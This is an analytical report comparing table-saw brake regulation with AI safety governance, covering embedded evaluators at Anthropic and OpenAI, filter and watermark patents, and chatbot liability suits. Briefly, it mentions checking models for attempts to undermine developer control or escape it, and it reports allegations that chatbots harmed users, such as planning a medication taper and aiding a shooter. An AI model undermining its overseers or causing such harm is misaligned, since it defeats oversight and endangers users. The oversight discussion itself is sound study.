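| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
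| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests |
| What the company may cut | Material in categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
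| What the evaluator may still disclose | What access it had, and whether it thought the cuts were justified | How the cuts affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access and weaker rights. At the lowest of its three levels, Anthropic chooses what the evaluator sees, and the report needs its approval.

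OpenAI's terms contain two further restrictions. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. According to a statement quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them.

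METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has OpenAI's own researchers as its main audience. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and that the whole programme falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

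The right to cut material has already limited what an outside assessor could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which seems broader than the agreed categories in its October announcement.

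*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had held even stronger rights over this earlier METR review, including a veto, but made no cuts. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report. The likely explanation is that deeper access turns up more trade secrets, so an evaluator who sees more may be able to publish a smaller share of it.

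A British parliamentary committee then asked for the complete version. The assessment had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the cuts make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a committee can check the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

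### How independent the evaluators are

OSHA requires a recognised laboratory to be independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests, but those manufacturers still pay its fees and can take their business elsewhere. Some AI evaluators depend less on money from the companies they evaluate. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing and has to approve the staff. Anthropic has been discussing embedded evaluations that METR and other non-profits would fund themselves. But it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, and says a pooled fund or governments should eventually pay evaluators.

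Personal ties are a greater concern. In September 2026, before Anthropic published its terms, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, by the newsletter writer Gyges (2026), argued that METR would struggle to meet the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These ties probably haven't made METR timid, given its harsh review of Anthropic's risk report, but readers can't tell how much harsher a reviewer without them would have been.

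Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. If a saw fails UL's test, the maker doesn't get the mark and may lose the customers who require it. If METR finds a serious fault in a model, it can publish a criticism, but Anthropic can release the model anyway. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. METR can say more in public than bank examiners, who mostly keep their findings confidential, but it has much less power over the company it examines. The law gives the examiners' agency power over the bank, and the bank cannot remove them.

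The evaluators also lack an agreed standard. A laboratory tests a saw against limits that a panel has published, and another laboratory can repeat the test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardised safety claims and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, and that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

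Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial remedy: the developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove them. Apollo will try this at OpenAI with four claims, including that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. Specific claims give the evaluator something definite to test, even without an industry standard. However, the developer still chooses the claims and could pick ones that are easy to satisfy.

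EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish ideas by 15 December 2026 for how governments could back such evaluators, covering who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent. Public money would help, but a rule that stopped developers from ending an evaluator's access after a bad report would probably help more. A government could start by making this rule a condition of its own AI contracts.

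## Dealing with patents and market power

When one company owns the patents on a safeguard, a law requiring that safeguard lets the company charge more, because competitors who dislike the price can no longer leave it off. They have to pay, invent a version that avoids the patents, or stop selling the product. CPSC acknowledged in its 2023 proposal that a "single supplier", SawStop, dominated the market for active injury mitigation (AIM). The agency could not estimate what a licence would cost, and it had no legal power to license patents or control prices.

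### Why nobody took a licence

Stephen Gass and his partners first hoped to license the brake to the big makers for 8 percent of each saw's wholesale price. A 2004 newspaper article based on interviews with them gives that figure. The saw makers' trade group, the Power Tool Institute (PTI), attached the article to a letter that gives the same figure, *Petition CP03-2 Public Meeting Held May 30, 2006* (2006). PTI now says the demand was 8 percent of the retail price, which would be considerably more. Ryobi came closest to a deal in 2002. According to the technology site Hackaday (2017), it would have paid 3 percent of the wholesale price, rising to 8 percent if the industry adopted the brake, but it never signed.

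An 8 percent royalty on a saw with a wholesale price of $300 is $24. CPSC's lowest estimate of the manufacturing cost of AIM was $193, so the royalty was probably not the main expense. But when the royalty is based on the price of the whole saw, a manufacturer pays more for the same brake on a more expensive saw. On a $2,000 cabinet saw, the royalty would be $160. According to Stuart, Stanley Black & Decker told CPSC that any royalty should reflect only the sensing and braking parts. CPSC estimated the cost of those parts at $58 to $74.

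PTI also complained in 2006 that Gass had only a prototype when the makers evaluated it, and that they found damp wood could set it off. PTI said he would not cover their losses if the design failed and wanted to own any improvements they made. These terms may have mattered more than the royalty, since a manufacturer would have had to finish the design and carry the legal risk without owning the improvements it made.

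SawStop became less willing to license once it sold its own saws. Stanley Black & Decker said that it, Bosch and Ryobi each asked for a licence in 2009 and SawStop refused. In 2011 Gass told Grizzly, another saw company, that royalties would bring in less than selling the same number of saws himself. He promised "non-discriminatory licenses to all manufacturers" if CPSC required AIM, and suggested that Grizzly lobby for the rule if it was serious. When Grizzly's chief executive asked again in August 2023, SawStop's chief executive replied, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our near future."

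Grizzly chose which letters to publish, but they fit the rest of the record. The makers rejected the brake when it was unproven, and by the time they asked for it, SawStop had a business to protect and refused.

### The antitrust suit and the Bosch saw

SawStop believed the makers had agreed among themselves to refuse the brake. Appeals judges Agee and Wynn (2018), in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated*, described the evidence in the light most favourable to SawStop, as the law required at that stage. By their account, a Black & Decker official warned Gass in October 2000 that the industry would "get together and squish" his company if he asked CPSC for a mandate. In 2001 PTI's members voted to pool their test data and jointly develop a rival sensor. By June 2002 all the licensing talks had failed.

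A former Ryobi engineer described the vote in court in February 2010, and SawStop sued almost exactly four years later. Antitrust law gives a plaintiff four years to sue, and SawStop argued that this period should start with the engineer's testimony because the makers had hidden their agreement. The court disagreed and ruled that the claim had expired by 2007. SawStop's vice president had read a public notice of the makers' joint research in 2003, Gass had accused them of collusion in a newspaper in 2004, and a law firm had warned SawStop about the time limit in 2006.

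Makita settled separately, according to Law360's *Powertool Co. Makita Exits Saw-Safety Tool Boycott Suit*. No court decided whether there had been a boycott. PTI says each company evaluated the brake and rejected it independently.

SawStop had more success against a single competitor. In July 2015 it asked the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe US patents, to keep out Bosch's new saw. SawStop cited six patents and later withdrew two. Bosch infringed two of the other four, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Certain Table Saws Incorporating Active Injury Mitigation Technology and Components Thereof* (2019). Both concern AIM, and Bosch's saw infringed them even though it used a piston instead of a brake. On 27 January 2017 the commission barred the saw and its cartridges from import and ordered Bosch's US company to stop selling those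 already in the country.

The trade commission had to consider public health before issuing the order. It accepted that AIM could spare users serious injuries, but reasoned that they could buy SawStop's portable saw instead. SawStop had shown that it could double production of that saw within two weeks. After the order, the public could still buy a portable saw with AIM, but only from SawStop. Less than four months later, CPSC proposed a rule that relied on makers having several ways to comply.

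The two companies settled in August 2018 on secret terms. Bosch later said it had no current plans to bring the saw back, according to a letter that CPSC commissioner Feldman (2023) wrote to SawStop and its owner. Feldman withdrew the rule two years after the letter, as acting chairman.

### Four remedies

CPSC answered the monopoly charge mainly by requiring a result and leaving the method open. It pointed to Bosch's piston and the magnets in the Felder Group's saw as evidence that other methods existed. A performance requirement protects competition if each patent covers one particular device, but some of SawStop's patents appear to be much broader. PTI cites one, due to expire in 2026, on using the blade's angular momentum to retract it, and says others cover any system that reacts quickly enough. If that is right, a maker could hardly pass the test without infringing. Gass said in 2004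 that it would be "difficult to come up with anything" outside all of his company's patents.

In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder, the company CPSC had presented as a new alternative. Such suits can fail, and Bosch had defeated two of the four patents the trade commission ruled on. But a company deciding whether to retool a factory has to consider the risk of being sued, and PTI estimates that a patent case costs each side at least $7 million to $10 million. PTI says its members' joint venture has developed a sensor that reacts faster than SawStop's and costs less to reset, but that anyone who sold it would face a patent suit.

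CPSC proposed 36 months between publishing the rule and enforcing it, although the law normally allows no more than 180 days. The agency expected a redesign to take one to three years and hoped the extra time would also lead to new devices and licensing deals. PTI objected that makers could not legally build or test a prototype until the relevant patents expired. US patent law does cover making and using an invention, with only a very narrow exception for experiments, but the objection is hard to reconcile with PTI's claim that its joint venture has already developed a better system.

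Both remedies would have mattered less if SawStop had remained committed to licensing its patents. Gass promised in 2011 to license them, but in July 2017 TTS Tooltechnic Systems, the German owner of Festool, acquired the company. In 2019 the head of TTS's North American business told CPSC that he was unwilling to "craft a workable license structure" until doing so no longer looked futile.

On 28 February 2024 SawStop offered to give up US Patent 9,724,840, which opponents had called their key obstacle, according to SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard (SawStop 2024). The offer had two weaknesses. It would take effect only when the rule did, so makers would have had to spend the 36 months before then designing saws around a patent that was still in force. SawStop could have fixed this by offering to give up the patent on the day CPSC published the final rule. The offer also covered only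 one of more than 100 patents. Howard told the commissioners, "We are not a gatekeeper," and said he knew of no other patents that would hold competitors back.

The Felder suit came less than three months later and involved three other patents. Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, took the suit as proof that SawStop was a gatekeeper after all. Some commissioners had already accused its owner of "rent-seeking", according to Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public*.

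Stanley Black & Decker proposed a stronger version of the pledge. Before adopting any rule, CPSC would obtain a binding commitment from SawStop and TTS to license every necessary patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Both companies would also give up the right to block sales by any maker willing to pay. Much earlier, CPSC's commissioners had adopted motions on a patent policy and on a binding commitment of this kind (*Record of Commission Action*, 2017), but six years later Feldman knew of no such commitment on the record.

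CPSC could not order SawStop to sign, but it could probably have refused to finish the rule until SawStop did. This looks like the best remedy, because it works even if the patents are very broad. A court might still have had to decide what royalty was fair.

The last option was to wait for the patents to expire. Patents generally last twenty years from filing, and the two that Bosch infringed had expired by the time of the 2023 proposal. PTI says others run into the 2030s, and an owner that keeps patenting improvements can extend the wait. On CPSC's corrected figures, each year of sales without AIM means losing at least $1.11 billion in net benefits. If the rule led to sales of 540,000 saws a year at an average wholesale price of $1,000, a generous assumption, an 8 percent royalty would be about $43 million a year, so it makes little sense to wait years to avoid paying it.

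The critics' best argument was that nothing limited the royalty to 8 percent. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) told CPSC that the rule would have "the effect of instituting a monopoly", according to NAM's *Table Saw Standard Would Cost Manufacturers*. CPSC conceded that the existing suppliers might "exert significant power" for a time, and that small makers would probably leave the market if they could not get acceptable licences.

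Rival systems existed for large industrial saws, and Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* names Altendorf's and Felder's. But PTI says Altendorf's overhead cameras add more than $15,000 and don't suit small portable saws, which make up most of the market. The rule's text did not create a monopoly, but critics had good reason to expect one for portable saws as long as SawStop refused to commit to licences.

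### Who would gain from mandatory AI safeguards

No company controls AI misuse filters the way SawStop controlled the brake. Anthropic has published how its filter works, though not the trained filter itself. Meta, Google and OpenAI have released filters that anyone can download and run. Some of the methods may be patented, but OpenAI has said it will use its patents only defensively. That promise has conditions, so a regulator planning a mandate should ask for a firmer commitment, as Stanley Black & Decker did.

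Content marks carry more risk of a SawStop problem. The specification for attaching a signed record of origin to a file is public and free to use, and Google has released the code for its text watermark. But watermarking is an older field in which companies such as Digimarc hold many patents, so a law that named one technique could give its owner control of the market. Also, if only the company that made a mark can read it, everyone else depends on that company to check a suspicious image. A rule could avoid both problems by specifying which edits a mark must survive and requiring that anyone be able to read it.

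Fixed costs are a more likely source of market power than patents. A small developer can download a filter for free, but it still has to adapt the filter, hire people to attack it, and deal with users whose requests it wrongly blocks. Suppose this costs $2 million a year. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, and 20 percent for one with sales of $10 million. The saw rule would have had a similar effect. Seven of the 23 companies supplying table saws were small, and redesigning a single model would have cost $100,000 to $700,000.

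Large developers also see more attacks, which gives them better data for improving their filters. They could share some of this data with smaller companies. PTI's members registered their joint research with the Justice Department under a law that limits antitrust damages for such projects, and AI companies could do the same.

Makers of open-weight models cannot keep a filter or a content mark on copies that other people run, or shut those copies down, however much they spend. A law that held the original developer responsible for every later copy would in practice ban the release of open weights, and many customers would move to companies that sell access to closed models.

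Critics say the large laboratories want this. In 2023 the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun accused them of exaggerating the danger to get rules that would hurt open models. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy" in October 2025. The critics can point to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who asked Congress in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Licensing tends to favour companies that already have lawyers and testing teams.

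The record since then fits this theory only partly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a 2024 California bill that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train, an amount few of their smaller rivals could afford. The law California passed in 2025 places its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Rules like these put most of the cost on large companies. A company's interest in a rule is also poor evidence about whether the safeguard works, since Gass stood to make a great deal of money from a mandate and his brake did stop the blade.

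The critics have a stronger case when a rule makes no allowance for open weights. Legislators could require whoever runs a model as a public service to filter it, since a hosting company can add a free filter to an open-weight model as easily as to its own. They could also base exemptions on what a model can do with its safeguards removed rather than on the developer's size, because a small company can also release a dangerous model. These rules would leave most open-weight developers free to publish. But for a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon, regulators would have to either allow unfiltered copies or forbid the release, and forbidding it would benefit the closed laboratories even if regulators didn't intend that.

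## Using lawsuits over missing safeguards

An injured person can sue a manufacturer for leaving out a safeguard without waiting for a regulator or a standards panel. If enough suits succeed, leaving the safeguard out costs more than fitting it. Carlos Osorio won $1.5 million over a saw that lacked the brake, but the big saw makers kept selling saws without it. Similar suits against AI companies were mostly at an early stage in late 2026, and no jury seems to have decided one.

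### Negligence and defective design

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, put the idea into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Strictly, the right-hand side should count only the harm that the precaution would prevent. For a bench saw, CPSC's 2023 figures put that at $3,153 and the cost of its rule at no more than $1,210. Courts rarely do the sum this explicitly, though, and Osorio's jury decided his case thirteen years before CPSC published those numbers.

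A design defect claim is about the product rather than the company's conduct, so a careful company can still lose. The injured person usually has to propose a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer, practical version the company should have sold. Massachusetts, where Osorio sued, is less strict about this than many states. Torruella noted in the Osorio appeal that the state's highest court once upheld a verdict against a snowmobile maker even though the only evidence of the defect was the snowmobile itself.

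Both claims also require proof that the missing safeguard would have prevented or reduced the harm. Osorio could prove this fairly easily because his hand touched the spinning blade, and that contact is what triggers the brake. Proving it is much harder in a suit over a conversation with an AI system.

### Two tugs without radios

A manufacturer will reply that other manufacturers don't fit the safeguard either. The standard answer is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions. In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges towards New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed forecasts that would have led them to take shelter.

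Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. Judge Hand still held the owner liable, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Kierans and colleagues summarise his reasoning as comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. Common practice still counts as evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't a complete defence.

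The brake fits this rule quite well, except that a tug owner in 1928 could buy a radio and put it on the tug, whereas nobody sold a portable saw with the brake when Osorio was hurt in April 2005. SawStop's first saw had been on sale for five months by then, and the company didn't release a portable one until 2015.

### Osorio's case against Ryobi

Osorio was cutting a piece of wood lengthwise on a small Ryobi saw when his left hand slipped into the blade. He was using neither the blade guard nor the rip fence, the guide that keeps the wood straight. He sued for negligence and for breach of the implied warranty of merchantability. Massachusetts law attaches this warranty to a sale as a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purposes, and a claim for breaching it works much like a design defect claim.

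The trial lasted eight days, and Gass was Osorio's main witness. The jury had to weigh five factors:

| Factor | Osorio's side | Ryobi's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the danger is | The blade severely injured his hand | He was largely to blame himself |
| How likely it is | Users commonly remove the guard and fence, and Ryobi should have planned for it | He would have been safer with both in place |
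| Whether a safer design is feasible | Gass had shown Ryobi the brake in 2000, and Ryobi was developing its own sensor with competitors | A small saw might not withstand the shock of stopping the blade |
| What the safer design costs | Gass said "less than $150" | That is a large addition to a $179 saw |
| What else the change would do | Workers could still carry the saw between sites | The saw would be larger and heavier, and wet or treated wood could set off the brake |

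The jury found for Osorio and awarded $1.5 million. It also found him 35 percent at fault, which would have reduced the award to $975,000 on the negligence claim alone. He kept the full amount because he had also won on the warranty claim, where his own carelessness didn't reduce the damages.

Gass was a vulnerable witness because he stood to profit if the makers needed his licence. Abnormal Use's *First Circuit Upholds $1.5 Million Verdict Against Table Saw Manufacturer*, a critical post on a product liability blog, emphasised this and asked why every major maker had turned the brake down if it was so revolutionary. Gass's interest gave the jury good reason to treat his cost estimate carefully, and CPSC's later estimates of $193 to $651 suggest that it was too low. The makers' refusal is weaker evidence because, under *The T.J. Hooper*, an industry's common practice is not enough to prove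 that the practice is reasonable. Torruella also rejected a manufacturers' group's argument that it is easiest to show a safer design is feasible when it is already on the market.

Ryobi argued on appeal that Osorio was in effect challenging every cheap, light bench saw. Courts have generally refused to hold a company liable for selling a whole class of product, such as cigarettes, when the claimant proposes no safer version. Ryobi wanted the court to apply the same principle when the safer version would be a different kind of product. It cited a case in which an appeals court refused to call a Volkswagen microbus defective for protecting people less well in a crash than an ordinary car. It also cited a case in which a court accepted a bullet-resistant vest that covered less of the body but let the wearer move more freely.

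Torruella answered that a plaintiff condemns a whole class of product only when he offers no alternative design. Osorio had offered one, and the two sides had argued for hours about its weight and cost. Osorio also did not have to prove that the brake's benefits exceeded its costs, because Massachusetts leaves the jury to weigh them.

This answer is legally correct, but it doesn't fully meet Ryobi's practical objection. Gass himself estimated that the brake would have raised the saw's price by up to 84 percent. A contractor who wants a cheap, light saw may regard one with the brake as a different product. The appeals court decided only that a reasonable jury could side with Osorio, and another jury could reasonably have sided with Ryobi.

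Osorio also alleged that the makers had agreed not to adopt the brake because, if any of them did, the others would face greater liability for leaving it off. SawStop's antitrust suit failed without settling whether they had, but each maker had a reason to worry about liability even if they never discussed it. Under the federal rules of evidence, an injured person generally can't use a company's later safety improvement to prove that its earlier products were defective. Most federal courts don't extend this protection to improvements made by other companies. If DeWalt had fitted the brake, the change would have been hard to use as evidence against DeWalt's old saws but fairly easy to use against Ryobi's.

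### What the verdict changed

Ryobi told Gorton, the trial judge, that the verdict would in effect eliminate an entire class of products. Gorton called this unpersuasive and declined to speculate about the effect on the industry. He also noted that the model that injured Osorio was no longer on the market and that Ryobi's current version apparently had a better guard. The better guard was probably due to the UL standard rather than the lawsuit, since the deadline for modular guards passed two months before the verdict.

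The brake itself didn't spread. Bosch was the only big maker to sell a saw with active injury mitigation, and it did so briefly, six years after the verdict.

The verdict also did not guarantee that the next injured person would win. In *Stollings v. Ryobi* (2013), a man injured when the wood kicked back argued that his saw should have had a riving knife or an automatic brake, but an Illinois jury found for Ryobi. An appeals court ordered a new trial. It found that Ryobi's lawyer had improperly told the jury that the suit was part of a joint venture between Stollings's lawyer and Gass to force makers to license the brake. It also held that the trial judge should have let the jury hear an expert who compared the brake's cost with the injuries it would prevent.

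A verdict like Osorio's orders one company to pay one person, but doesn't order anyone to change a saw. Another person injured by the same Ryobi model might be able to use the finding against Ryobi, but not against DeWalt or Bosch, which never had a chance to defend themselves. The law even discourages juries from trying to do more. When Osorio's lawyer asked the jury to "send a message" to Ryobi's management, Torruella considered this the most troubling part of the lawyer's conduct because it resembled a request for punishment rather than compensation.

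Makers also had a financial reason to pay awards rather than fit the brake. CPSC's figures imply that they sell roughly half a million bench saws a year. At $150 a saw, fitting the brake to all of them would cost $75 million a year, as much as 50 awards the size of Osorio's. Emergency departments treat about 16,100 bench-saw injuries a year, so roughly one in 320 would have had to lead to such an award before fitting the brake saved makers money. Legal fees lower that threshold, and so does passing part of the brake's cost on to buyers through higher prices. But most people who cut themselves don't sue, and a claimant needs expensive experts to take a design case to trial.

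CPSC withdrew its proposed rule in 2025, but that doesn't prevent new suits. Since the agency never issued a standard for the brake, the makers can't claim to have met one. The Consumer Product Safety Act also bars companies from using the agency's failure to act as evidence in an injury case, although a court might treat dropping a proposed rule after a long proceeding differently.

### Garcia and whether a chatbot is a product

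The first major ruling on a chatbot came in a suit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI, mostly ones playing characters from *Game of Thrones*. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had provided the company's computing and later rehired the founders.

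In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so Conway decided only that Garcia would have a case if she could prove her account.

The company argued that its app was a service, which would have ended the product liability claims. Conway held instead that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, and they have dismissed suits that blamed violence on video games or *Dungeons & Dragons*. But Garcia also complained about design choices, including that the company didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed its characters with human mannerisms. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which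 someone hit by a Lyft driver argued that the design of the Lyft app had distracted the driver.

This division makes it easier to sue over some missing safeguards than others. An age check is clearly part of the app's design, whereas a rule about what the chatbot may say comes close to the content that product law doesn't cover. Crisis response involves both, because a company can end a conversation or alert a parent without judging an idea, but it also has to change the chatbot's replies.

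The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech, because the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words produced by a language model count as speech.

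*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, called Judge Conway's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argued that she was wrong. Their objection is reasonable, since people read chatbot answers for information and ideas much as they read books. But Conway left open whether those answers are protected speech, and a later court could protect them while still requiring an age check.

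The company argued that it wasn't negligent because it had no duty to prevent a user's suicide. Conway found that it did owe a duty, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. On causation in the product claim, she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. Proving causation at trial would have been harder. Setzer had a therapist and a diagnosis of anxiety and a mood disorder, and Garcia would have had to separate the app's effect from everything else in his life.

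A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that the defendants had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

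Because the case settled, Conway's order remains one trial judge's view, which other judges can follow or ignore. Soon after the order, Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early wins might give claimants "false hope". But the suits may already have affected the product. In late 2025, before settling, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Politicians were also pressing the company by then, so the change can't be credited to the lawsuits alone, but it is bigger than any that Osorio's verdict brought about at Ryobi.

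### Raine and the suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They allege that OpenAI already had technology to cut off certain conversations and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it when users talked about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

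This is a better alternative design than Osorio had, because OpenAI wouldn't have to license an invention from a competitor or prove that it fits a different machine. The law may also help the Raines, who sued in California. The five factors in Osorio's case came originally from a California decision, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under *Barker*, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

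OpenAI can still argue about the fifth factor, the change's other effects. Ending the conversation might leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to, and a crude filter would also cut off novelists and worried friends. OpenAI's answer to the suit focuses on what ChatGPT did, saying that it repeatedly refused Raine's questions about self-harm and directed him to people or crisis services "more than 100 times", as quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. If that is right, OpenAI had a safeguard, and the dispute is about whether it was good enough. The number of referrals is weak evidence that it was, because a chatbot can give someone a helpline number and then continue a harmful conversation.

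On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how users reach emergency services. It added parental controls about a month later. As with Character.AI, bad publicity and the threat of legislation probably mattered in addition to the risk of damages.

Many similar cases are now before one California judge. In February 2026, the California Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together separate suits. There were twelve, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The judge was still deciding how to proceed,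 and the litigation could last for years.

The newer suits go well beyond suicide prevention:

- The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, says ChatGPT's safeguards were too weak for a child, in a suit described by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them. His father asks why OpenAI talks to children at all, which is in effect a demand for an age limit.
- The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, says OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn of the risks. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt this suit in favour of a related state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He didn't rule on whether ChatGPT was defective.
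- The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. The obvious missing safeguard is a refusal to plan such a change without a doctor.
- A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it.

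The shooting case will be a hard test for lawsuits over missing misuse filters, because the gunman himself decided to act after receiving the chatbot's answer. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, negligence claims of this sort will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case. The article also describes courts as unlikely to extend strict product liability to language models, since they have usually treated software as a service.

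A court can occasionally order a safeguard directly. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), a California judge told OpenAI in April 2026 to keep one man's account suspended for about three weeks. His former girlfriend had said that he used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. The order covered only his use of ChatGPT and didn't require OpenAI to detect stalkers in general.

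### Suits by state attorneys general

A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can ask for more than compensation. State consumer protection laws generally let courts impose penalties and order a company to change its practices for everyone in the state. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

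The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't, particularly for children. They also say that some guardrails are easy to bypass, that the company tested its models too little before release, and that it collected children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

A deception claim avoids some of the difficulties in Garcia's case. The state doesn't have to show that a chatbot is a product, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising. But a company can correct a false safety claim by withdrawing it, without making its chatbot safer. The states will get safeguards only if a judge or a settlement specifies them. According to *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026), a comment on the Florida suit, the complaint gives other claimants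 a playbook and lawmakers a list of problems to address, even if Florida loses.

### When a voluntary standard becomes evidence

Courts can also use a voluntary standard to decide what reasonable care requires. Kierans and colleagues argue that this already gives AI standards legal force, because US judges often look to "customs and standards" in negligence cases. A claimant could show that NIST told developers to measure a certain risk and that the defendant never did.

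The argument follows from ordinary negligence law, but "legal force" is somewhat too strong a term. A jury may consider a standard but doesn't have to follow it. Conway found a duty of care based on the foreseeable risk alone. A company could also follow NIST's framework closely and still release a chatbot that responds poorly to users in crisis.

Following a standard is only a partial defence, for the same reason that following common practice is. Torruella quoted an earlier Massachusetts ruling that lawyers may tell the jury industry standards should be stricter. An AI developer with a management certificate could therefore still lose to a claimant who shows that a better filter was available at a reasonable price. Developers have made that easier to show by publishing their methods and releasing free filters, which the saw makers never did with their joint sensor.

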